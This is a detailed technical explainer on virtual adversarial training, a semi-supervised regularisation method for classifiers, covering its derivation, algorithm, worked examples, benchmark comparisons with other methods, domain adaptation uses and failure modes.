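A binary classifier with $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$ makes this concrete. Let $q(r)$ be its probability at $x+r$. Differentiating the divergence gives

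$$\nabla_r D = (q(r)-p)\,w .$$

At $r=0$ the two probabilities are equal, so the gradient is zero, even though moving along $w$ changes the prediction. With a known label of 1, the gradient of the loss would be $(q-1)\,w$, which is not zero.

The second-order term therefore determines the perturbation. For small $r$,

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H r ,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ with respect to $r$, taken at $r=0$. It has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. In terms of these,

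$$r^\top H r = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(u_i\cdot r)^2 .$$

For a perturbation of length $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when the perturbation points along $u_1$. So, to second order, $r_{\text{vadv}} = \epsilon u_1$ and the LDS is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, identify $H$ as a Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how sharply a distribution responds to a change in what it depends on:

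$$H = \sum_y p(y|x)\, g_y g_y^\top, \qquad g_y = \nabla_x \log p(y|x).$$

This form contains only first derivatives of the network's outputs. The vectors $g_y$, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, so with ten classes at most nine eigenvalues can be nonzero. An MNIST image can move in 784 perpendicular directions, and at most nine of them change the prediction to this order.

### Finding the direction without the matrix

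For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, $H$ has about 9.4 million entries. Computing its eigenvectors takes time that grows with the cube of the input dimension, and training would require this for every image at every step. VAT avoids this computation with two standard numerical methods.

Power iteration starts from a random unit vector $d$ and repeats the update

$$d \leftarrow \frac{Hd}{\|Hd\|} .$$

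Each multiplication by $H$ scales the component of $d$ along $u_i$ by $\lambda_i$, so the component along $u_1$ eventually dominates. Suppose that $H$ has eigenvalues 5 and 1, and that $d$ starts with components 0.6 along $u_1$ and 0.8 along $u_2$, which puts it 53° from $u_1$. One multiplication gives components 3 and 0.8 and reduces the angle to 15°. A second reduces it to 3°. Convergence is slow only when the two largest eigenvalues are close, and it fails only if the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to $u_1$.

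The update still seems to need $H$, but a finite difference supplies the product $Hd$ directly. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as $r$ moves, so for a small number $\xi$

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d) - \nabla_r D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi} .$$

Because the gradient at $x$ is zero, which ruled out the first-order step, one of the two terms in the difference drops out. The division by $\xi$ also drops out when the update rescales $d$ to length one. This leaves a single gradient, taken a tiny distance from $x$. Computing it by backpropagation takes about as much computation as an ordinary training gradient. Miyato and colleagues noted in 2015 that an exact method for computing $Hd$ already existed, but they didn't use it because some deep learning software of the time made it awkward to program.

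### The algorithm

For each input $x$ in a batch, one training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the class probabilities at $x$ and store them as a fixed target.
2. Draw a random vector from a Gaussian distribution and scale it to length one, which gives $d$.
3. Compute $g = \nabla_r D(r)$ at $r = \xi d$ by backpropagation, and replace $d$ with $g/\|g\|$. Do this $K$ times.
4. Set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \epsilon d$.
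5. Compute the divergence between the stored target and the prediction at $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$, and differentiate it with respect to $\theta$, treating both the target and $r_{\text{vadv}}$ as constants.
6. Average these gradients over the batch, multiply by $\alpha$, add the gradient of the labelled loss, and update $\theta$.

The algorithm box in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor $\epsilon$ in the fourth step, so anyone who copied it literally would always use a perturbation of length one. The paper's formula for the perturbation includes the factor, as does the algorithm box in the 2015 paper.

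The fifth step departs from the plain derivative by treating two quantities as constants. Since $r_{\text{vadv}}$ depends on $\theta$, a full derivative would include a term for how the perturbation moves as the parameters change. In the 2015 experiments, this term was so volatile that training with it did not regularise effectively. Leaving it out gave smoother models and lower test error. Mathematically, the omission should do little harm, because if $r_{\text{vadv}}$ is the exact maximiser, shifting it slightly along the sphere of radius $\epsilon$ does not change the divergence to first order, so the missing term is zero.

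Treating the clean prediction as a fixed target lowered the test error further. Otherwise, training could reduce the divergence by moving the clean prediction towards the perturbed one, which is less reliable.

Each step takes $K+2$ backpropagations: $K$ for the direction, one for the LDS gradient and one for the labelled loss. With $K=1$ that makes three, compared with one in ordinary training. The comparison assumes batches of equal size. In their semi-supervised experiments on CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues used 32 images per step for the labelled loss and 128 for the LDS, so most of the computation went into the LDS. Measured training time can also be lower than the count suggests. In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) found that each pass through the CIFAR-10 data took 1.37 times as long with VAT as with supervised training.

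### A worked example

Take the binary classifier again, with $\|w\| = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The worst perturbation then changes the score by 1. Differentiating the gradient $(q(r)-p)\,w$ once more gives

$$H = p(1-p)\,w w^\top .$$

This matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $25\,p(1-p)$, whose eigenvector is parallel to $w$. One power iteration finds this eigenvector exactly from almost any starting vector. The second-order penalty is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_1 = 0.5\,p(1-p)$. The table compares this penalty with the exact divergence for a step of length 0.2 in either direction along $w$.

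| Prediction $p$ | Distance to boundary | Second-order penalty | Exact, towards the boundary | Exact, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

A point on the decision boundary contributes about 17 times as much to the exact worst-case penalty as a point classified with 99% confidence. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking $w$, which makes the score less steep, or by moving the boundary away from the point, which pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1. Moving the boundary into an empty gap does not raise the penalty at other points. VAT therefore favours boundaries in sparse regions, consistent with the cluster assumption, without estimating where the data are dense.

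Miyato and colleagues show this on a two-dimensional dataset with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the LDS was high along the boundary. After ten updates, the boundary still ran through the data. Further training moved it out of the data until each cluster had a single label.

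Kim and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of this process. It considers only classifiers whose predicted class never changes within a small distance of any dense region, and chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled points. If few inputs have ambiguous labels, the probability that this classifier disagrees with the best possible one outside the ambiguous region falls exponentially with the number of labels. The proof relies on such a classifier giving each cluster a single class, so it is enough for the correctly labelled points in each cluster to outnumber the mislabelled ones. The theorem does not cover VAT itself, which penalises a divergence instead of requiring that the class never change, and checks only one perturbation per point.

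### The sign of the perturbation

If the eigenvector $u_1$ maximises the quadratic form, so does $-u_1$. In the worked example, power iteration ends at $+w/\|w\|$ or $-w/\|w\|$ depending on whether the random start has a positive or negative component along $w$, so the perturbation points away from the boundary half of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that for logistic regression and a small radius, the true worst-case perturbation always points towards the boundary.

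At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the wrong sign roughly halves the penalty for a confident point, as the last row of the table shows. The reduction is much greater at larger radii. With $\epsilon = 1$, a step towards the boundary from the point with $p = 0.99$ crosses it and gives a divergence of 0.86, while the opposite step gives 0.04. The second-order formula predicts 0.12 for both. VAT uses this formula only to choose the direction, then evaluates the actual divergence at the perturbed point, so it can detect a crossing that the curvature at $x$ does not reveal.

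To fix this, Kim and colleagues propose evaluating the divergence at both $+\epsilon u_1$ and $-\epsilon u_1$ and keeping the larger. Their experiments combine this with another change to VAT, so they do not show how much the sign correction contributes on its own. Shadow, a software library for semi-supervised learning, offers a similar correction, absent from the original VAT, as an option. The random start changes from step to step, so a given image receives both signs during training, which probably explains why VAT works without the correction.

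In a deep network, the perturbation can also point away from the boundary because the predicted probability has small local bumps. VAT reduces this problem during training by smoothing out the bumps. Kim and colleagues illustrated this by moving MNIST images along the adversarial direction. The moved images still looked much like the original digits when the network was trained without the VAT penalty, but with the penalty they looked like mixtures of two digits, as one would expect of points near a boundary.

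### Comparison with random perturbations

Random perturbation training (RPT) is the natural control for VAT. It uses the same loss with $K=0$, so the perturbation is simply the random starting direction scaled to length $\epsilon$. Averaged over directions in $d$ dimensions, its second-order penalty is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2d}\sum_i\lambda_i \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1$$

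for VAT. With ten classes at most nine eigenvalues are nonzero, so on MNIST the random penalty is at most 9/784, or about 1%, of the VAT penalty at the same radius.

Training on noisy inputs misses the sensitive directions for the same reason. In *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate that for radio signals described by 256 numbers, random noise has at most a 1.2% chance of coming within 78.5° of the most sensitive direction, so they use a VAT perturbation instead.

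A larger $\alpha$ or $\epsilon$ can compensate for RPT's weaker penalty, but the two methods still penalise models differently. As Abbas and colleagues point out, VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue, whereas RPT penalises the sum of the eigenvalues. RPT gives the same penalty to a model with eigenvalues 4 and 0 as to one with 2 and 2, but VAT penalises the first more because its sensitivity is concentrated in one direction. VAT also does not push the model to become flatter in directions where it is already less sensitive, and some of that sensitivity may help it tell the classes apart.

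RPT also has a noisier training gradient than VAT. Most random directions barely change the prediction and a few change it a lot, so the RPT penalty varies widely from draw to draw. When $H$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the penalty's standard deviation is about 1.4 times its mean. One power iteration removes most of this variation.

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the lower noise explains VAT's advantage. They measured the standard deviation of the regularisation gradient relative to the length of its average. This relative noise was higher for RPT during most of the early training, and on MNIST it reached three times the value for VAT. They then gave RPT nine random perturbations per input and averaged the nine gradients, which cuts the noise from the random directions to a third. They also tuned $\alpha$ to 7 for RPT and left it at 1 for VAT. With these changes, RPT's relative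 noise at the start of training was no greater than VAT's, but VAT still had the lower error and was more robust to virtual adversarial perturbations.

Lower noise alone therefore does not explain VAT's advantage, and Miyato and colleagues attribute much of it to taking a maximum instead of an average. One weakness of the control is that both methods used a radius of 2, the best value for VAT on MNIST, while RPT may do better with a larger one. But VAT also had lower error in the benchmark tests, for which Miyato and colleagues searched for the best RPT radius among values up to 50.

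### Invariance to parametrisation

The LDS depends only on the function from inputs to predictions, so it does not matter how the parameters express that function. Miyato and colleagues explained this in 2015 with linear regression. If the prediction is a Gaussian with mean $\theta\cdot x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence at the worst perturbation is exactly

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

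which has the same form as weight decay. The two nevertheless part ways if one writes the same model with each slope as the cube of a parameter. A slope of 8 then corresponds to a parameter of 2. Weight decay adds $8^2 = 64$ in the original version and $2^2 = 4$ in the new one, although the predictions are identical. The VAT penalty is proportional to 64 in both.

Neural networks have this ambiguity. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the weight decay penalty but not the predictions or the LDS. The LDS therefore avoids the earlier problem that the user of a deep network cannot tell how a penalty on the weights affects its output.

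The invariance applies to the best solution under the VAT objective, but the path that gradient descent takes towards it still depends on the parametrisation. The invariance also does not extend to the inputs. Rescaling the pixels changes which images lie within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ and can change the most sensitive direction. Miyato and colleagues whitened CIFAR-10, which removes correlations between pixels and gives all directions similar variance, so their radius there is a distance between whitened images.

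### Choosing the settings

VAT has two main settings, the radius $\epsilon$ and the weight $\alpha$. At small radii they are interchangeable, because the penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha\,\epsilon^2\lambda_1 .$$

When the radius is small, doubling it has the same effect as multiplying the weight by four, so tuning one of the two is enough. This no longer holds at larger radii. In the worked example with $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives 3.1 for a point on the boundary, where the exact divergence is 1.8, and 0.12 for the 99% point, where the exact worst case is 0.86. A large radius shifts some of the penalty from points on the boundary to confident points whose perturbations cross it, and changing $\alpha$ cannot reproduce this shift. Abbas and colleagues make the same distinction for random noise, where the weight controls only the strength of the penalty, while the noise level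 also controls how local it is.

Miyato and colleagues recommend tuning $\epsilon$ first. On MNIST, $\alpha = 1$ gave the best validation results, and they kept that value in all their benchmark experiments.

A single power iteration was enough in those experiments. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 14.18% for $K=1$, 14.19% for $K=2$ and 14.25% for $K=4$, which is well within the variation between runs. Going from $K=0$ to $K=1$ made the trained models clearly smoother, but further iterations made no difference. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue must be much larger than the second. Another possible explanation is that $H$ has few nonzero eigenvalues. Even if the two largest are similar, one multiplication by $H$ removes every insensitive direction and leaves a perturbation that changes the prediction substantially. Miyato and colleagues warn that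 other datasets and models may need more iterations. TensorFlow also defaults to one iteration.

The finite-difference step $\xi$ matters less. It should be small because the Hessian describes the divergence only near $r=0$, but if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the change in the gradient. Miyato and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ throughout, and Zhao and colleagues used the same value in 2026. In the binary example, any value gives the right direction because the gradient is always a multiple of $w$. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) saw no significant effect from changing $\xi$ in a related method that limits how steeply a network's output can change.

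VAT also has a more basic limitation. It finds the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive very close to $x$, then moves a distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. In a nonlinear network, this may not be the direction that changes the prediction most at distance $\epsilon$. Terjék says the equivalent step in his own method is crude and takes little computation, and he draws the length of the perturbation at random so that the penalty applies at several scales.

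### Too large a radius

If the radius is too large, VAT trains the classifier to give the same prediction for images that no longer show the same thing. Miyato and colleagues found that the perturbed images were hard to tell from the originals at small radii, but almost unrecognisable at the radius with the lowest validation error on CIFAR-10. At larger radii the error rose, which they attributed to smoothing the classifier's predictions over unnatural images it will never encounter.

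The best radius is therefore much larger than the invisible changes that motivate work on adversarial examples. A radius chosen to lower test error may defend poorly against small attacks, and vice versa.

Kim and colleagues tested their variant of VAT with different radii on MNIST with 100 labels. The test error was 2.1% at $\epsilon = 1$, 1.1% at 1.5, 1.4% at 2 and 4.4% at 4. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar danger for radio signals, which they call semantic drift. A perturbation large enough to turn one kind of signal into another changes the true class, but the loss still trains the model to keep its old prediction. They add a second loss to keep the perturbed signal's internal representation close to the original's.

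### Wrong predictions as targets

The LDS measures whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. Suppose the binary classifier gives an unlabelled circle a 99% probability of being a cross. The circle's worst-case penalty is 0.007, the same as for a cross classified correctly with the same confidence, so the LDS does not push the prediction towards the right class. It even discourages the correction, because moving the boundary back across the point would first raise the penalty to 0.120. If the model misclassifies a whole cluster, VAT makes those wrong predictions more stable.

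Only the labelled examples can prevent this. Miyato and colleagues justify using predictions as targets by arguing that they should be close to the true label distribution when there are many labelled examples. This argument is weakest when labels are scarce, which is when semi-supervised learning is most needed.

Kim and colleagues ran VAT on MNIST with only 20 labels. It classified 67% of the test images correctly, compared with the 98.6% that Miyato and colleagues had reported with 100 labels. With 20 labels, accuracy also fluctuated and declined during training. These results are what one would expect if the network were reinforcing its own mistakes, though Kim and colleagues did not check the targets directly.

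Their variant reached 96% with the same number of labels, so 20 labels can be enough to identify the digits. It creates artificial points by pushing real images along their adversarial directions until they lie near the boundary, and trains the network to put these points in an extra class. This draws the boundary towards the gaps between clusters while the LDS pushes it away from the data. The artificial points lie in real gaps only if the classifier is already reasonably good, so Kim and colleagues start the extra loss at zero weight and increase it gradually.

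## What virtual adversarial training gains, with and without labels

VAT's objective never compares one unlabelled point with another, so in the two-dimensional experiment, eight labels could spread to 1,000 unlabelled points only as the decision boundary moved.

### How a few labels spread

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with $\rho(x)$ training points per unit length. The classifier is $p = 1/(1+e^{-k(x-b)})$, where $b$ is the position of the boundary and $k$ its steepness. The second-order VAT penalty at each point is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2k^2p(1-p)$, which is only substantial near $b$. If the density barely changes across that narrow band, the penalties add up to

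$$\tfrac12\epsilon^2k^2\rho(b)\int p(1-p)\,dx = \tfrac12\epsilon^2k\,\rho(b).$$

The total is proportional to the density of the data at the boundary, so training moves the boundary towards sparser regions. Inside an evenly dense cluster, the density is the same in every direction, so the labelled examples determine which way the boundary moves. Suppose the boundary cuts through a cluster that contains one labelled cross. The loss on that cross pushes the boundary away from it, and the model now classifies every unlabelled point the boundary passes as a cross. Once the boundary reaches the edge of the cluster, where the data thins out, the VAT penalty moves it into the gap. Miyato and colleagues compare this to label propagation, an older algorithm that gives nearby points similar labels.

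### What entropy minimisation adds

The formula also shows a weakness. Training can lower the penalty by reducing $k$, which leaves the boundary inside the cluster and makes the predictions around it vague. For their harder semi-supervised tasks, Miyato and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, the average entropy of the predictions:

$$-\frac{1}{N_l+N_u}\sum_x\sum_y p(y|x,\theta)\log p(y|x,\theta).$$

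Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For two classes it is 0.69 at 50% confidence and 0.06 at 99%, so minimising it favours confident predictions. On the line, the entropies add up to about $3.3\,\rho(b)/k$, which is also proportional to the density at the boundary but falls as the boundary becomes steeper.

Entropy minimisation has the opposite weakness when used alone. A flexible network can make its predictions change abruptly between two neighbouring points of the same cluster, so that every training point gets a confident prediction and the boundary stays where it was. VAT penalises that steepness. With both penalties, making the boundary flatter or steeper is not enough to avoid a penalty. At the best steepness, the combined penalty is proportional to $\epsilon\rho(b)$, and only moving the boundary to where the data are sparser lowers it further.

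### Results with full labels

VAT can also help when every training example has a label. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues tested it on two artificial datasets, "Moons" and "Circles", whose classes lie along two curves. Each dataset had only 16 training points in a 100-dimensional space, a setup chosen so that a network could easily overfit. Without a regulariser, the network fitted all 16 points but drew a clearly wrong boundary. Averaged over 50 repetitions, VAT and adversarial training had much lower test error than weight decay, dropout or random perturbations. The other methods could also produce very smooth models, but only by flattening the predictions everywhere, which reduced accuracy.

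The 2017 experiments used real images. The MNIST network had four hidden layers, of 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 units, and no information about which pixels were neighbours. For CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues used Conv-Large, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. Conv-Large already included dropout. The table gives the test errors.

| Training method | MNIST, 60,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels |
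|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| RPT | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 0.79% | – |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 0.71% | – |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% |

On MNIST, VAT reduced the number of mistakes from 111 to 64 in 10,000 images. Random perturbations alone achieved more than half of that reduction, and a little under half of the reduction on CIFAR-10, so a large part of the benefit came from smoothing of any kind. VAT and L2 adversarial training differed by only seven images on MNIST, and the standard deviations over repeated runs were about five and three images. This difference is weak evidence that the model's own prediction makes a better target than the true label.

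Better architectures reduced error more than VAT did. DenseNet, a 190-layer network, had already reached 3.46% error on CIFAR-10. Miyato and colleagues chose a mediocre network so that they could attribute any improvement to the regulariser.

### Results with few labels

The gains were larger when most training images had no label. With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, the error was 6.81% for RPT and 1.36% for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the errors were 1.58% and 1.27%, so choosing the most sensitive direction mattered more when there were fewer labels. With 100 labels, VAT's error also varied less across random choices of labelled images and starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 1.30 for RPT. Several methods that also learned to model the images themselves had lower errors than VAT, the lowest being 0.93%.

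The other two benchmarks were CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, with 1,000 labels. Conv-Small is a smaller convolutional network than Conv-Large. "Augmentation" here means shifting images slightly and, where appropriate, flipping them.

| Network and method | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-Small, RPT | 8.41% | 18.56% |
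| Conv-Small, VAT | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Conv-Large, VAT | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| Conv-Large, VAT and entropy minimisation | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Conv-Large, VAT and augmentation | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| Conv-Large, all three | 3.86% | 10.55% |

The combination of VAT and entropy minimisation had the lowest error of any method in the 2017 comparison, with or without augmentation. On SVHN, VAT alone had a higher error than the Π-model, which trains a network to give the same prediction for an image on two passes with different random noise and augmentation. The Π-model's error was 5.43% without augmentation and 4.82% with it. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, VAT alone was level with an earlier method that reached 11.29% error using rotations, stretching and shearing.

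Mild augmentation reduced VAT's error on CIFAR-10 by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for entropy minimisation. Shifts and flips evidently helped in a way that worst-case perturbations did not.

### Comparison under equal conditions

The 2017 results do not include a supervised baseline for the tasks with 4,000 and 1,000 labels, so they do not show how much the unlabelled images helped. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) supplied such a baseline in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They reimplemented VAT and its main competitors on one network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet. Each method, and the baseline trained only on the labelled images, got 1,000 trials to find good settings.

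| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT and entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Pseudo-labelling treats the network's confident predictions as labels. Mean Teacher takes its targets from a running average of the network's past weights. VAT did best of the single methods on CIFAR-10, where it removed about a third of the baseline's errors, and it tied with Mean Teacher on SVHN. This is stronger evidence for VAT than the original comparison, because the network and the tuning effort were the same for every method.

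The same experiments showed that earlier work had exaggerated the value of unlabelled data by comparing against weak baselines. In the original Π-model results on CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled data cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%. With a well-tuned baseline, Oliver and colleagues measured a fall from 20.26% to 16.37%. Another group, using a different network and no unlabelled images, had reported a supervised baseline of 13.60%, slightly better than VAT's result in these experiments.

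A network trained first on ImageNet, a large labelled photograph collection, and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error of 12.09%, lower than any semi-supervised method in the comparison. This approach requires a large, related, labelled dataset.

#### Small validation sets

Tuning also needs labelled examples, and the benchmark experiments used an unrealistic number of them. SVHN experiments typically trained on 1,000 labels and chose settings using about 7,000 more, which anyone applying the method in practice would use for training.

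A realistic validation set may be too small to tell the methods apart. Suppose someone with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images sets aside another 400 for validation. At an error of 14%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.7 points, almost as large as the 2.0-point difference between VAT and Mean Teacher. With 5,000 validation images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. *DMT* (2020), which describes another semi-supervised method, used only 200 validation images, so each image changed the measured accuracy by half a point. To get more information from each image, it scored the probability given to the correct class instead of counting right and wrong answers.

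Later work is less pessimistic about tuning. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) gave every method the same computing time and a validation set of realistic size, and found that tuning was workable and often necessary. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* (2021) followed the protocol of Oliver and colleagues, with 100 hours of GPU time per model and dataset. It acknowledges that large validation sets make tuning stable but conflict with the purpose of methods meant for scarce labels. VAT should be less affected than most methods because it works well when only the radius is tuned, although the 1,000-trial comparison did not test this.

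#### Unlabelled images from other classes

Benchmarks usually create unlabelled data by deleting labels, so every unlabelled image belongs to one of the known classes. Oliver and colleagues give an example where this would not hold. Someone wants to recognise ten people, has a few photographs of each, and adds a large collection of unlabelled faces, almost none of which belong to those ten people.

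They found that performance can fall drastically when the unlabelled data have a different mix of classes from the labelled data. The density argument suggests why this can hurt VAT. Examples of the strangers form dense regions of their own, and the penalty moves the boundary out of those regions too, even if the best boundary between two of the ten people runs through them. Entropy minimisation worsens the problem by training the network to identify each stranger confidently as one of the ten.

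### Why strong augmentation overtook VAT

Two later methods, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA, 2019) and FixMatch (2020), replaced small perturbations with drastic changes to the image, such as large rotations, colour shifts and blanked-out patches. Both reduced the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels to between 4% and 5%, compared with 13.86% for VAT on the same type of Wide ResNet. FixMatch needed only 250 labels to reach about 5%.

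UDA's loss is very similar to VAT's. If $a(x)$ is a randomly augmented copy of the image, the core of the loss is

$$\text{KL}\big(p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y|a(x),\theta)\big),$$

which is the LDS with $a(x)$ in place of $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$. FixMatch makes a prediction on a mildly augmented copy and, if the network is at least 95% confident, uses the predicted class as the label for a strongly augmented copy. Both methods also changed other parts of training, so augmentation may not explain the whole improvement. But the 2.8 points that VAT itself gained from shifts and flips point the same way.

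Augmentation has the advantage of using human knowledge about which changes preserve the class. VAT uses only the network's current predictions and a distance between images, and pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. If a vertical stroke in an MNIST digit is 20 pixels tall and two wide, with white pixels equal to 1 and black pixels equal to 0, moving it one pixel sideways changes 40 pixels, an L2 distance of 6.3. The digit is the same, but the shifted image lies far outside the radius of 2 that worked best for VAT on MNIST. Within that radius, a perturbation can change four pixels completely, which may be enough to close the top of a thinly drawn 4 and turn it into a 9.

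A larger radius does not solve this, because it adds harmful changes along with the harmless ones. Qi and Luo describe the alternative as keeping predictions stable along the data manifold, the lower-dimensional region of input space where real examples lie. Shifting or rotating an image moves it along the manifold and can produce an image with very different pixel values. The direction that most changes a network's prediction often leads off the manifold, to images a camera would not produce.

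### Adapting to a new domain

In domain adaptation, a related problem, the labelled and unlabelled data come from different sources. For example, a classifier learns to recognise walking and sitting from one person's phone sensors and must then work for another person, whose recordings have no labels. The first person's data is the source domain and the second person's is the target domain. A boundary that runs between clusters in the source data may cut through clusters in the target data.

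In 2018, Shu and colleagues proposed DIRT-T, which uses VAT and entropy minimisation to move the boundary out of the dense regions of the target data. It starts from domain-adversarial training (DANN), which trains the network to produce internal features that cannot be used to tell which domain an input came from. This gives the target clusters roughly the right labels. A final stage then refines the boundary in small steps, using only the target data. The method can correct a boundary that cuts through the edge of a target cluster, but not one that puts a whole cluster in the wrong class.

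In *CPDA*, Ott and Mutschler (2026) compared DIRT-T with about 30 other methods on sensor recordings and other time series. Since DIRT-T builds on DANN, comparing the two roughly shows what smoothing and entropy minimisation add. The table gives results for a convolutional network, averaged over many pairs of people. Macro-F1 averages over classes, so rare activities count as much as common ones.

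| Dataset | Measure | No adaptation | DANN | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHAR | Accuracy | 63.9% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| UCI HAR | Accuracy | 74.3% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| WISDM | Accuracy | 55.2% | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| WISDM | Macro-F1 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 34.5% |

DIRT-T gained three to five points over DANN on the first two datasets. On WISDM it lost two points of accuracy and more than ten of macro-F1, which left it below the unadapted classifier on macro-F1. The most likely reason is that it neglected the rarer activities. If a small cluster lies close to a large one, merging the two makes the predictions smooth and confident, and there are few labels to prevent this. The choice of network also mattered. With a residual network on UCI HAR, DIRT-T scored 80.6%, while the best older method scored 88.2%.

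Ott and Mutschler also include a VAT term in their own method, CPDA, which matches the source and target data class by class. The target data have no labels, so CPDA relies on the network's predicted classes, and the VAT term is meant to limit the damage from wrong predictions. CPDA did better than DIRT-T on WISDM, with a macro-F1 of 44.5%, so a VAT term does not by itself cause the neglect of rare classes. They tried weights from 0.01 to 0.25 for this term but not zero, so their results do not show how much VAT contributes.

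### Recent uses and what VAT contributes to them

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were mostly using VAT as one component of a larger method. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) measures how much it contributes. The detector was trained with student and teacher networks, as in Mean Teacher, on a dataset in which one image in twelve had labels. A loss that concentrates on confident predictions raised average precision by 3.60 points, and a form of VAT added another 0.82. This form of VAT chooses between perturbations computed from the student and from the teacher. It scored 0.2 to 0.9 points higher than versions restricted to one of them, so a good part of the small gain may depend on that choice.

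The contribution was larger in Zhao and colleagues' radio-signal classifier, which recognises how a transmitter encodes data. They first trained it without labels, using VAT perturbations and the consistency loss that guards against semantic drift. They then trained it on one labelled example of each of 11 encoding schemes at each of 20 noise levels, 220 in total. Its accuracy was 43.8%, and fell to 34.9% without the perturbations and the consistency loss.

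Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole drop of 8.9 points to the missing perturbation, but another of their experiments suggests it accounts for only part of the drop. When they kept the perturbation and set the weight of the consistency loss to zero, accuracy was 38.4%. This suggests that the perturbation accounts for about 3.5 points and the loss for the other 5.5. These figures are uncertain because accuracy varied by two or three points between neighbouring settings of the loss weight.

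VAT remains a reasonable choice for data such as radio signals and sensor recordings. A slightly rotated photograph of a dog clearly still shows a dog, but it takes expertise to know which changes preserve the class of a radio signal. For example, some schemes encode data in the phase of the wave, and Zhao and colleagues warn that rotating the phase can turn one symbol into another. VAT needs only a differentiable classifier and a radius, not a list of safe transformations. It can also be used alongside safe transformations where they exist. Zhao and colleagues paired each VAT-perturbed signal with a copy altered by standard changes such as time shifts and added noise.

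### When VAT fails

VAT relies on the data being sparse at the border between classes, which isn't the case when the classes overlap too much. For example, if two equally common classes have inputs that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 apart, the density midway between them is 27% of its peak, and a boundary there misclassifies only 2.3% of inputs. As the centres move closer, the dip in density becomes shallower, and it disappears when they are 2 apart. The best boundary is still midway, with an error of 16% at that separation, but if the centres are any closer, it lies where the data are densest. The VAT penalty then pushes the boundary away from its best position, and only the labelled examples counteract this.

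Labels can also be unrepresentative. Miyato and colleagues chose their 100 labelled digits at random, so the small variation between their runs is little evidence of how VAT performs when labels are collected with a bias. Suppose none of the labelled sevens has a bar through its stem. Barred sevens may form a separate cluster, and if the network initially classifies most of them as another digit, VAT will spread that error to the whole cluster. More unlabelled data would define the cluster more sharply but wouldn't correct its label.

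The third danger is a radius large enough to push an example into another class. In the radio experiments, accuracy hardly changed for radii between 0.1 and 0.3, then fell to 41.3% at 0.4 and 41.0% at 0.5. Searching more exactly for the worst direction seemed to do similar harm. Accuracy was 43.8% with one power iteration, 41.7% with two and 40.8% with five, whereas extra iterations had made no difference on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more aggressive perturbations crossed into other classes. If so, using only one iteration also protects the classifier, because a perturbation that misses the worst direction is less likely to change the signal's true class.

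## The same penalty in robust classifiers, language models and control policies

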